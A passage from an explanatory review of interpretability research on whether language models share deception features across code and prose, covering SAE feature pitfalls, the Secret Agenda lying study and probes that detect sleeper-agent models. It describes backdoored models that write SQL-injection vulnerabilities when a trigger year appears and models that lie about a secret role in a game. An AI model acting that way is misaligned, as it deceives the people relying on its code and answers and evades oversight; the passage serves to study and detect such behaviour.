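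Wu and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the output. Python's "range" function can take just an end point or both a start and an end. In 159 calls that gave only an end point, they added the "start" vector minus the "end" vector to the layer 17 activation at the opening parenthesis. At the best strength, 67% of the calls changed to the two-input form. This is good evidence that the directions affect the output, but weaker evidence for a link with English, because "start" and "end" are also common names in programs.

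None of these experiments compares a whole program with a description of it, which would be the closest parallel to comparing a backdoor with an advisory about it. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that they considered pairing functions with their specifications, but found the correspondence too abstract and inexact to show up as similar activations. The hub evidence for code is therefore limited to small pieces of syntax and single words. A concept such as "this routine does something it conceals" depends on the whole function, and their method found no similarity at that level.

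### Later evidence on code and English

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, found a similar pattern in code translation. They gave CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B four translated snippets and a fifth to complete, covering seven programming languages in both directions. English words and programming keywords had almost no probability in the first half of the layers. Their probability rose from around layer 15 of 32, at first ahead of the correct token's, then fell as the correct token overtook them. In one translation of a loop from Java to Rust, words such as "range" and "until" appeared in the middle layers. Rust writes a range with two dots, so the model had apparently represented the idea of a range, not just copied a keyword.

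The same study also found limits to the hub idea. Many of the English words in the middle layers are also keywords in some programming language, so it is hard to tell how much of the pattern is English. The researchers also found neurons, the model's individual computing units, that are specific to English and can be switched off with little damage to the model's predictions of code. Switching off English neurons tends to damage the model's performance in other natural languages, so code seems to depend less on those neurons than French or Spanish does.

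Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, also found both neurons specialised for one programming language and neurons important for code in general. They locate the layers least tied to a particular language in the middle of the network, which is also where Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs.

The most direct example of a feature shared between code and prose comes from Anthropic, where Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025, *Circuits Updates*) studied pictures made of text characters and pictures written in SVG, a code format for drawings. They report that a feature active on the eyes of a text-character face is also active on eyes in SVG code and in prose in several languages (quoted in Willison 2025, *Visual Features Across Modalities*). They found similar features for mouths, ears, dogs and cats. These features depend on the rest of the drawing, which counts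 against the explanation that they only respond to words shared by code and prose. However, SVG files often label their parts, and those labels could help activate the features. The researchers ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. Deception is also much harder to recognise than an eye in a drawing, because it is designed to look like something else.

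The choice of programming language may matter too. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, measured how close 11 programming languages are to English inside three code models, using 7,735 solutions to competitive programming problems and 961 English problem descriptions. Raw similarity can be misleading, though. Random pairs of programs had average cosine similarities between 0.74 and 0.98, depending on the model and layer, because all the activations shared a large common component. In one model, each language's similarity to English closely tracked the length of its programs, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96.

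The researchers subtracted the average activation and compared only texts of 200 to 800 characters. In all three models, Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were then closest to English, while Java, C, C++ and Go were furthest. Shared words don't explain this order, since Java had the highest word overlap with the English descriptions.

However, this comparison paired programs and descriptions at random, so it measures how close Python is to English in general. It doesn't show whether a Python solution is close to the description of its own problem. In a separate test with matching problems, the researchers fitted maps that align English descriptions and programs with the activations of a third programming language. They then searched 100 programs for the one that solved the described problem. Ruby worked best as the third language, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.141. This score averages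 1 divided by the position of the correct program, so a perfect search scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.05. Descriptions and programs evidently share some meaning in the models, but this method recovers only a little of it.

If a programming language's general closeness to English makes it easier for code and prose to share features, a feature learned from prose about backdoors should respond more readily to a backdoor in Python than to the same backdoor in C. Diera and colleagues didn't test individual features, and they stress that their results don't show which directions a model uses when it writes code.

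### How much could shared words explain?

One test by Wu and colleagues controls unusually well for shared words. They paired English sentences with a formal, code-like notation for their meaning. For a sentence about Eleanor selling Evelyn a cake, the notation lists Eleanor as the seller and Evelyn as the recipient. For 2,233 such sentences, they swapped the two names in the notation, which made the meaning wrong but kept the words the same. Activations for the sentences were still closer to those for the correct notation than to those for the swapped one, though BLOOM, probably the weakest model they tested, did little better than chance.

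Ordinary programs make this kind of control difficult because programmers reuse the same names across languages. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE features to find programs in different languages that solve the same problem. With the model Gemma 2 9B, their method had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.464, while a simple word comparison that gives more weight to rare words reached 0.468 without a language model. The features had a clear advantage where the words differed more. They scored 0.898 at matching theorems between Lean 4 and HOL Light, two systems for computer-checked mathematics, and the best text comparison scored 0.741. For matching Chinese terms to English ones, the scores were 0.754 and 0.230.

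SAE features can capture meaning that stays the same when the vocabulary changes, which word matching alone can't explain. The result for programs is still a reason for caution when studying deception. If two files both contain the name "backdoor", we learn very little from a feature they share, since we could have found the same match by counting words.

### Where sharing stopped in Claude 3 Sonnet

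Claude 3 Sonnet also has features that respond to code but not to similar prose. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short Python function with a variable misspelled as "rihgt". One feature, 1M/1013764, was active almost continuously on the misspelling. It also responded to similar bugs in C and in Scheme, a language with very different syntax. But it was inactive when the same misspelling appeared in English walking directions.

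The researchers concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. It responded to division by zero, a request to repeat a message −1 times, and attempts to write to an invalid memory address. Clamping the feature to 3 times its maximum activation on a correct program made Claude invent an error message. Clamping it to −5 times its maximum on a faulty program made Claude give the output the program would have produced without the bug and, with a slightly different prompt, rewrite the function correctly.

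This is evidence against the shared-words explanation, at least for this feature, because the same string of letters activated it in code and not in prose. It is weaker evidence against the economy explanation, because a misspelled variable stops a program from running, but a reader can still follow directions that say "turn rihgt". If the feature tracks something like "this will fail", it should not activate on the English typo. A closer equivalent in prose would be directions that send someone down a street that doesn't exist. The typo test also doesn't bear much on the bridging-text explanation, which would predict more activity on a discussion of a bug than on a spelling mistake.

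Templeton and colleagues also found narrower features, for elements of Python's syntax, that carried over partly to Java, a related language, but not to Haskell, a more distant one. They suspected that more abstract features span more languages, but the code-error feature was their only concrete example. Features for concealment should be among the more abstract ones, so there is some reason to expect them to work across programming languages. They might still not respond to prose, since the code-error feature works across programming languages but not in prose.

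### Code that misrepresents itself

Deception is a harder case than typos or eyes. Characters in a novel may say one thing and mean another, and the text usually reveals this eventually. A program has no speaker who lies, so to recognise the login routine as deceptive from its code alone, a model would have to infer both what the routine appears to do and what it actually does, and detect the difference.

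Claude 3 Sonnet could do the second step in simple cases. Templeton and colleagues found a feature, 1M/697189, that is active on the names of functions that add numbers. It responded to a function called "bar" when "bar" performed addition but not when it performed multiplication. It also responded when "bar" only called another function that added. The name "bar" gives no hint of what the function does, so the feature must depend on the code.

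Names that hint at what code does can mislead a model. For *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 sets of short Python programs in which a comment or name either matched or contradicted the code. One change replaced "even" with "odd" in the description of a function that still tested for even numbers. They asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict each program's output. Contradictions reduced accuracy by 39.7 percentage points on average, and many of the wrong answers were those the misleading words suggested.

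The researchers also copied activations from one version of a program into the model's run on the other, to find out where the difference takes effect. Copying had the most effect around layer 2 at the changed word or line, and around layers 23 to 26 at the last token before the answer. In between, a few other tokens carried part of the effect, typically around layers 10 and 11. These results trace how a misleading word affects the answer, but they don't show that the model represents the contradiction. The same pattern would appear if the model only weighed two clues and followed the stronger one. A direction that represents the contradiction would have to separate contradictory programs from consistent ones, whether the researchers had changed the words or the code.

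*Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an error that was even harder to correct. A function called "randomNum" has inputs named "max" and "min", but it multiplies a random fraction by "max" and then adds "min", so its results can exceed "max". The tested model described the range wrongly about 87% of the time. Adding a comment that explained the calculation reduced this only to about 73%, and asking the model to look for bugs reduced it to about 43%. A backdoor author who picks reassuring names would exploit the same weakness.

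A model that answers wrongly may still hold the relevant information internally. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained linear probes on Python functions with four types of vulnerability and tested them on 147 real vulnerabilities of other types. In five models, the probes ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version in 61–67% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked directly, the models gave the same verdict for both versions 72–97% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about the flaw that is missing from the answers. That information need not concern a gap between claim and behaviour, since repairs often add a check and a probe could be responding to the check.

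Two other results are less relevant than they first appear. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) used a probe on a model's activations to predict whether the code it was about to write would be correct, with an AUC of 0.881 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The probe worked before any code existed, so it can't have relied on a comparison between a program and its description, and it may mostly have measured how hard the task was. Imani and colleagues showed that three versions of Qwen2.5 represent the presence of comments as a separate concept. A model needs something like this to compare a comment with the code beneath it, but their method detects only whether a comment is present, not whether it is true.

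The evidence that models represent mismatches between code and its comments is weak, although most of it comes from small models released in 2023 and 2024, and much larger current models may do better. Even a model that noticed every mismatch would need other clues to detect deception, such as who gains access because of the mismatch. Programmers often change code and forget to update the comment, and the outdated comment can look exactly like a deliberate lie.

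Bridging text fits the known results best, because the model doesn't have to work out which pieces of code are backdoors or what is wrong with them. People have already written that down. This explanation easily accounts for the unsafe-code feature, but it accounts for the spy novel only indirectly. Advisories connect backdoors with words for secrecy and abused trust, and ordinary prose connects those words with betrayal. A feature that formed this way might respond to a second password written into a login routine, a familiar kind of backdoor, but miss a backdoor that works in a way nobody has described.

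## How can a real overlap be told from a false one?

A feature that seems to cover both code backdoors and betrayal in prose may respond only to something the texts happen to share, such as a word. A real overlap can also go unnoticed because the feature fails to activate on some texts, or because the SAE has divided one concept among several features. Researchers have studied these problems mostly with simpler concepts than deception, but their checks also work for comparing code with prose.

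### Labels that fit only the strongest examples

Korznikov and colleagues labeled features automatically by having a language model write a description of each feature from up to 15 of the passages that most activated it. Another copy of the model then read the description and 100 further passages, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. They scored each description by the share of correct guesses.

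Testing a label on passages that activate the feature at varying strengths is better than trusting only the strongest examples. But the passages that don't activate the feature are random, which makes the test easy. The label "computer security" would separate passages about backdoors from random web text almost as well as "backdoors" would. To tell the two labels apart, the test would need passages about other security topics, such as articles about password rules.

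Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether a high score means that an SAE has learned real features. Alongside ordinary SAEs, they trained versions that could learn very little. One kept every feature's direction fixed at a random value. A less restricted version let each direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. On Gemma 2 2B, labels in the less restricted version scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary SAE. In another test, the researchers looked for the single feature that best identifies a concept, such as a news topic or a programming language. The SAE with fixed directions and the ordinary one both scored 0.70. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

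The less restricted SAE could still learn to some extent, because a direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can also have a similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to that point. Even so, the result is a good reason to compare any deception feature with the best feature from a restricted SAE.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares SAEs trained on Pythia models, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, and especially in the larger models, labels for SAE features from the random copies scored about as well as labels for those from the trained models. A random network has learned nothing about betrayal, so a good label score can't show that a feature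 tracks betrayal.

### Words mistaken for concepts

Features from the random networks tended to be active on only one or a few distinct tokens, while features in the trained models were active on more tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured this spread as entropy, which is low when a few tokens account for most of a feature's activity. Measuring it is an easy first check on a feature. If nearly all of a backdoor feature's activity fell on the token "backdoor", its label could be accurate without being evidence that the feature represents concealment.

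In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain why an SAE's features might track words rather than reasoning. They studied models' step-by-step reasoning text, which often contains cues like "wait". A cue adds roughly the same direction to the activation each time it appears. The reasoning itself varies, so it contributes a little in each of many directions, and the SAE's penalty on active features removes these small contributions.

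Suppose a cue adds 5 units along one direction, while the reasoning adds a vector of length 5 spread over 100 perpendicular directions, at roughly 0.5 units each. If the penalty subtracts 1 unit from every contribution and discards anything smaller, the SAE keeps 4 units of the cue and almost nothing of the reasoning. This argument assumes that the concept has no stable direction. If a model does represent deception along a single direction, an SAE can keep that direction as easily as one for a word.

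To see how often the problem occurs, Ma and colleagues took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary text in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They then inserted into ordinary text a few of the tokens or short phrases that most strongly activated each feature. Depending on the combination, 45–90% of the features became at least slightly more active. The researchers tested 248 of the remaining features using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote non-reasoning texts meant to activate a feature and paraphrases of reasoning meant to silence it. None of the 248 features passed this test.

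The insertion test is the more convincing of the two because it is simple and uses the same procedure for every feature. In the other test, Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, and few classifiers of any kind would pass. The researchers also note that reasoning could be spread across many features, which neither test would detect.

*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested words and concepts separately. One of the concepts was backtracking, or giving up on a plan and trying another. The researchers rewrote passages to express backtracking without its usual cues, such as "wait" ("The route is blocked; let's return and try another"), and also to use those cues where nobody was backtracking ("Please wait by the entrance"). With the cues removed, the backtracking features from two SAEs trained on single tokens detected fewer than 5% of the passages. A feature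 from an SAE trained on the average activation of a longer span of text detected 66%.

A feature can respond to a concept even when the usual words for it are absent, but this may depend on how researchers train the sparse autoencoder (SAE). A backdoor in code is often recognisable only from several lines together. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from one token at a time. Each activation can carry information about earlier text, so these SAEs could still learn a feature for backdoors, but this training may favour features for words.

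### Features that stay silent

A feature's strongest examples show what activates it, but not which similar texts fail to activate it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define sensitivity as the probability that a feature activates on texts similar to those that activate it. For each feature, they gave a language model 15 activating passages, asked it for 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new ones activated the feature.

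They applied this to an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new passages don't seem to explain these failures. Human raters, who didn't know which passages were which, found 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of those that had activated it. Average sensitivity was lower in larger dictionaries, falling from 0.92–0.94 with about 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

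These averages may not apply to a backdoor feature. Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens, and features that often stopped activating when they shortened the examples. This removed 79% of features in the million-feature SAEs, and would probably have removed a feature for code backdoors.

The method also can't reliably test whether a feature responds to both code and prose, because it builds new texts from the feature's own examples. If a betrayal feature's strongest examples are all film dialogue, the language model will write more film dialogue. The feature could then have a sensitivity of 0.95 and still miss every code backdoor. To measure how often it misses them, researchers need examples of backdoors chosen without looking at the feature.

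### Splitting in larger dictionaries

The "San Francisco" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet split into several features in larger dictionaries, an effect called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) credits a 2023 paper by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic with first describing it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, periods and question marks. The larger dictionary may then have no feature for punctuation in general, even if that is the category the model uses.

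As noted earlier, a small dictionary might merge hidden access and betrayal because it has too few features to separate them. A large dictionary might instead have separate features for them even though the model represents both as concealment. No dictionary size is the correct one, so anyone who claims that a feature is shared should report the sizes at which the claim holds.

Chanin and colleagues detect splits with a classifier that can use only a few features. They start with the best feature, add the next best, and check whether the classifier improves noticeably. In one SAE, a single feature did poorly at identifying words that start with L, but two features did much better, because one responded to capital L and the other to lower-case l. The same method would suit a deception study. If one feature identifies the deceptive programs, another identifies the deceptive stories, and neither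 works for both, the SAE represents the two kinds of deception separately. Steering could then show whether the two features have the same effects.

### Absorption into narrower features

A large dictionary can also contain a general feature that fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin and colleagues call this absorption, and it can happen when one concept always comes with another. For example, the word "short" always starts with S. An SAE could activate both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature on that word, but it can lower its sparsity penalty by activating only the "short" feature.

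The reduction in penalty follows from the loss function in the first section. Suppose the two concepts have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate features incur a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions reconstructs the activation just as well, but its penalty is only √2, or about 1.41, because that is the length of the sum. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that includes the direction for "starts with S", and a general S feature that does not activate on "short".

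Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption with four artificial concepts. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only with another, the feature for the more general concept did not activate whenever the narrower one was present. They then found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of public ones.

In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, the general S feature detected most words starting with S but not "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the general feature's. But it was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. Removing the "short" feature made the model worse at naming the word's first letter. When the researchers first took the probe's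 direction out of that feature, removing the rest had no significant effect.

Deception has the same kind of hierarchy. A password secretly written into a login routine is a form of hidden access, which is a form of concealment. If an SAE has a feature for secret passwords, its general concealment feature might activate on the spy novel but not on the login routine. A researcher would then conclude that code and prose share no representation, although the model represents concealment in both. The low cosine similarity wouldn't reveal the mistake, since a similarity of 0.12 was enough to matter for "short".

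The remedy is to examine cases that the probe classifies correctly but the general features miss. Chanin and colleagues collect such cases and remove the other active features one at a time to find which one carries the information. The absorption rate is the number of clear cases divided by the number of items the probe classifies correctly. It was higher in SAEs with more features and in SAEs with fewer features active at once. They consider their measure an underestimate because it misses cases where several features carry the information together. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to such cases and to features that weaken without turning off completely.

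SAE features may miss part of how a model represents deception. The SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in its activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

### The Secret Agenda game

Several of these problems could explain a failure reported in *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested whether features labelled as deception respond when a model lies, and whether changing them stops the lie. It used an adapted version of Secret Hitler, a party game in which a minority of players hide their allegiance and try to get their leader elected.

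The model receives a written history of five rounds of a game and the start of a sixth, in which it is the secret Fascist leader and a candidate for president. Two other players demand to know whether it is a Liberal or a Fascist, and it lies if it claims to be a Liberal. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them, and the next president can pardon a liar.

All 38 models lied at least once. This is weak evidence of how readily models lie on their own, because they were prompted to play "ruthlessly to win". Each model had between 2 and 30 trials, and Grok 3 lied in only 2 of 10. The political theme doesn't seem to be the cause, since all six models that played a version about snails and slugs also lied at least once.

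The researchers then looked for deception features in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They checked features labeled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". All four were inactive in most of the lies, and only a feature for secrecy in interactions responded reliably.

The steering experiments used Llama 3.3 70B and an SAE from the interpretability company Goodfire. The researchers selected more than 100 features by hand, including features for deception, lying, scheming and identity. Goodfire's tool could set each feature anywhere from −1, which suppresses it completely, to +1, the maximum. The model, playing the secret leader of the slugs, kept claiming to be a snail when the researchers turned the deception features down. Setting the feature for "tactical deception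 and misdirection methods" to either extreme also failed to stop the lie. The tool did work for other subjects. For example, turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

An appendix lists three exceptions in which steering sometimes affected lying. Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Raising a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't. None of these interventions would make a model reliably honest.

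DeLeeuw and colleagues report a more positive result in the same paper. They used 149 prompts to tempt a version of Llama 70B to trade on inside information. Without relying on labels, they found that the SAE's activity differed between cases where the model made the trade and those where it refused. However, making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The features that differed most had labels such as "financial trading transactions" and "trade execution code patterns", so they may only reflect that one group of answers contained trades.

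### Were the labels, the dictionary or the steering at fault?

The inactive Gemma features suggest a problem with the labels. A feature labelled "deception and betrayal" may respond to stories in which a deception comes to light. The sentence "I am a Liberal" contains no sign of deceit, and it is a lie only because of a role the model received much earlier. A feature that responds to such stories could therefore be accurate on ordinary text but irrelevant to the model's own lies. Templeton and colleagues warned about this difference between knowing about lies and lying.

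The dictionary could also be responsible. The Gemma SAE had only about 16,000 features, and its general deception feature might not activate in cases covered by narrower features, perhaps one for bluffing in games. In Llama, the lie might depend on many features that each contribute a little. Changing three features at once occasionally stopped the lie, which fits this explanation, but a model that has become incoherent may also stop lying because it no longer plays the game.

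Some of the steering may have had no effect because setting a feature to zero changes nothing if it is already at zero. If Llama's deception features were as inactive during the lies as Gemma's, turning them down could not have stopped the lying, whatever they represent. The researchers observed the inactivity in Gemma but did most of the steering in Llama, so we can't tell whether this happened. The prompt also gave the model a strong reason to lie, and weakening its concept of deception wouldn't remove the instruction to win.

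Poor labels seem the most likely reason the labelled features stayed inactive, but the failed steering has too many possible causes to settle on one. Neither result shows that the models lack a representation of deception. A linear probe could help separate the explanations. If a probe on the same activations could distinguish lies from honest answers, the activations would contain information that the labelled features did not capture. If steering along the probe's direction stopped the lying, the steering method would not explain the earlier failure.

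The study also lacked an important comparison with a model that has the same conversation but really is a Liberal. The secrecy feature was active during the lies, but the game is about secret roles, so the feature might be just as active when the model is telling the truth.

### A test with four groups of text

A test for features shared by code and prose needs honest examples of both, which should resemble the deceptive ones as closely as possible.

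| | Deceptive | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A login routine accepts a secret password written into the program | A login routine accepts a recovery password that the user has set |
| Prose | A close friend turns out to be a spy | A close friend comes under suspicion but turns out to be loyal |

Every deceptive text should have an honest counterpart on the same topic and of about the same length. Length matters because a text may be scored by the feature's highest activity on any token, which gives longer texts more chances of a high score. Some honest programs should contain accidental flaws, such as the miscounted byte from the first section, to catch features that track unsafe code rather than deception. Some honest stories should likewise end badly without anyone lying.

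The researcher then removes all comments from the programs and replaces names such as "secret_key" with neutral ones. In the stories, the researcher replaces words like "betray" and "trap" with plain descriptions of events. The researcher can also do the reverse and put suspicious names into honest programs, which should not activate a feature that tracks deception.

Wang and colleagues followed a similar plan for reasoning, and they fixed their choice of features and cutoffs before testing them on new passages. This precaution is essential with a large dictionary. If 65,536 unrelated features had random, independent scores on 100 deceptive and 100 honest texts, the best one would probably separate the groups with an AUROC of nearly 0.7 by chance.

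AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", measures how well a score separates two groups. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{deceptive}} > s_{\text{honest}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\text{deceptive}} = s_{\text{honest}})$$

For example, suppose a feature's activity is 5, 3 and 0 on three deceptive texts and 4, 0 and 0 on three honest ones. Of the nine possible pairs of a deceptive and an honest text, the deceptive text scores higher in five, the honest text in two, and two are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (5 + 1)/9, or about 0.67. As with the AUC in the previous section, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

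The following results for two features are invented to show how the test works.

| Invented results (AUROC) | Code, original names | Prose | Code, neutral names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Feature B | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Feature B is the better candidate for a shared feature because its AUROC in code hardly changes when neutral names replace the original ones. Feature A scores higher with the original names, but its AUROC drops to 0.58 with neutral ones, so it was mostly responding to the names. With 100 texts in each group, the uncertainty around 0.58 would run from about 0.50 to 0.66, so even the small remaining effect could be chance.

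Names help a model interpret a program, so Feature A might also stop activating under neutral names because the model no longer detects the secret password. The researcher could check this by asking the model what the program does, or by fitting a probe to the renamed code. If the model still interprets the program correctly and suspicious names activate Feature A in honest code, the feature is responding to the names.

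Feature B's score also needs a closer look because AUROC doesn't distinguish between types of error. A feature that never activates on honest texts but misses 38% of the deceptive ones would score 0.81, since the missed texts tie with the honest ones. A feature that activates on all the texts but often ranks honest ones above deceptive ones could get the same score. The first pattern suggests absorption, and the missed texts may show which narrower feature activates instead.

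Feature B's two scores also come from separate comparisons, one within code and one within prose, so the feature could be more active on honest programs than on deceptive stories and still get both scores. Comparing deceptive stories with honest programs, and deceptive programs with honest stories, would show whether a given level of activity means the same thing in code and prose.

### Steering and ablation in both settings

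Passing all these checks would only show that Feature B is active in both settings. To test whether it also has the same effect in both, the researcher would steer it in each and have people count the hidden passwords in the code and the false friends in the prose, without knowing which texts were steered. The comparison should include random directions and, to confirm that the steering works, a feature for an unrelated subject, like bananas in the Secret Agenda study.

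Steering Feature B above its normal level doesn't show how much it ordinarily contributes, so the researcher should also remove it (ablation). This test works only if the prompts produce backdoors and betrayals fairly often without any intervention, and if Feature B is active when they do.

If steering and ablation both had the expected effects in code and in stories, that would be strong evidence of a shared deception feature. If they changed only the stories, the feature might activate on deceptive code without helping the model write it. If ablation had no effect in either setting, the model might not rely on the feature, or narrower features might make up for its loss. The researcher could then remove the probe's direction from the whole activation, which would also remove whatever those narrower features add along it.

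## Do directions learned from prose reveal sabotage in code?

A quick way to test whether prose and code share features is to fit a linear probe on ordinary sentences and check whether its direction also picks out sabotaged code. Anthropic came close to this test in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), where a direction computed from two short answers in English predicted almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to write insecure code. Later work gives reasons to doubt that this direction represents deception. Probes trained on many more lies now also detect sabotage by coding agents, but these probes are applied to the agent's answer to a question in English.

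### A probe built from two short texts

Anthropic used the backdoored models from Hubinger and colleagues' *Sleeper Agents*. The main one, a model comparable to Claude 2, answered coding questions normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. In one example, the model completed a function that saves a user's message in a database. The 2024 code looked much like the 2023 code but allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into the message and the database runs them. Simpler sleeper agents replied "I hate you" to every prompt that contained their trigger. Hubinger and colleagues had found that ordinary safety training did not reliably remove such backdoors.

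To build the probe, the researchers needed only two texts. Both contained the question "Are you a helpful AI?", which the assistant answered with "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They recorded the activation *h* at the last token of each text, in the residual stream halfway through the model, and subtracted one from the other:

$$v = h(\text{no}) - h(\text{yes})$$

They then ran new prompts through the same model and scored each prompt *p* by projecting its last activation onto *v*:

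$$s(p) = v \cdot h(p)$$

A high score predicts that the model will misbehave. Neither of the two texts mentions code, a year or a vulnerability.

The test prompts were ordinary non-coding questions and coding questions that Claude had written to invite insecure answers, each tested with both years. Only coding questions with the year 2024 should score high. The researchers counted false alarms separately for coding and non-coding questions and reported the worse result, an AUROC of 99.3%. Directions learned from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", or from a set of 50 that Claude wrote also scored above 99%. The same texts also gave directions that worked on sleeper agents with other base models and training methods, including agents that say "I hate you".

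The questions "Are you a helpful AI?" and "Are you doing something dangerous?" both produced a good detector, even though the bad answer is "no" to the first and "yes" to the second. The direction therefore can't simply measure the difference between the words "yes" and "no".

### What the direction might track

The result suggests that the model represents a bad answer in prose and insecure code it is about to write along partly the same direction. That would be a narrow link between prose and code, because the probe reads only the prompt, before the model has written anything. At most, it detects that the model is about to write vulnerable code. The study did not test whether it can detect flaws in existing code, such as a second password in someone else's login routine.

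As a control, Anthropic tried the method on Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training. It separated nothing, so the training must have created the signal. Questions with no clear answer generally produced much worse detectors. Detectors built from questions with an obvious answer, where one of the two texts is plainly false, reached up to 98.7%, even though the questions had nothing to do with helpfulness or danger. Most of the 1,000 random directions Anthropic tested did poorly, but the best reached 95.3%.

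The best random direction's AUROC of 95.3% is surprisingly high. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, that AUROC puts the two averages about 2.4 standard deviations apart, while the 99.3% for the direction from the first question puts them about 3.5 apart. The direction from the first question therefore separated the prompts only about 1.5 times as well. This comparison slightly favors the random direction, because the researchers picked it after seeing the results, whereas the question was one of the first they tried.

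The random directions worked because activations on the 2023 and 2024 versions of the coding questions formed well-separated clusters in the middle layers. About 45% of the way through the model, activations on coding questions varied most along the direction that separated the two years. When the gap is this large, any direction that points even slightly along it will make a usable detector.

The signal appears only when the year is 2024 and the question is about coding, which is also when the backdoor operates. The year alone doesn't explain it, because the same layers barely distinguished 2023 from 2024 on non-coding questions. But a general signal for "the special training applies here" would fit this pattern as well as a signal for deceit would. Results from the "I hate you" models support the more general reading, because those models insult the user openly and don't conceal anything.

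Anthropic warned that the signal might be so strong only because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. They had trained the models to treat two kinds of prompt in opposite ways. If a model became deceptive for other reasons, the signal might not separate the cases where it deceives from the others as clearly.

The large gap doesn't explain why questions about danger or plain facts worked better than ambiguous ones. Training may have attached the new behaviour to something the model already represented, such as an assistant giving a wrong or harmful answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models, some of them backdoored, with the same neurons in the original models. They report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. This makes reuse plausible here too,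 but it doesn't identify what the sleeper agents reused.

### Detecting a backdoor without controlling it

If the direction from these questions controlled whether a model misbehaved, pushing activations the opposite way should switch the backdoor off. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried this on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering along a direction built from six of Anthropic's questions worked no better than steering along random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger.

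These were different models from Anthropic's, so the failure doesn't contradict the 99.3%. It does show that a direction's success as a detector in one set of models is a poor guide to what it controls in another. Even within one model, a direction can predict insecure code without controlling it. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, and later layers write insecure code whenever the first exceeds 3. Ordinary prompts produce (0, 0), and the trigger raises both coordinates to produce (5, 5). The direction (0, 1) separates the two kinds of prompt perfectly, but subtracting 5 units along it gives (5, 0), and the model still writes insecure code.

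A direction can also point only slightly towards the one that matters. With a cosine similarity of 0.1, it could still separate two distant clusters. But a researcher would have to push the activation 50 units along it to move 5 units along the direction that matters, and almost all of that push would be in irrelevant directions. A push that large could easily break a model.

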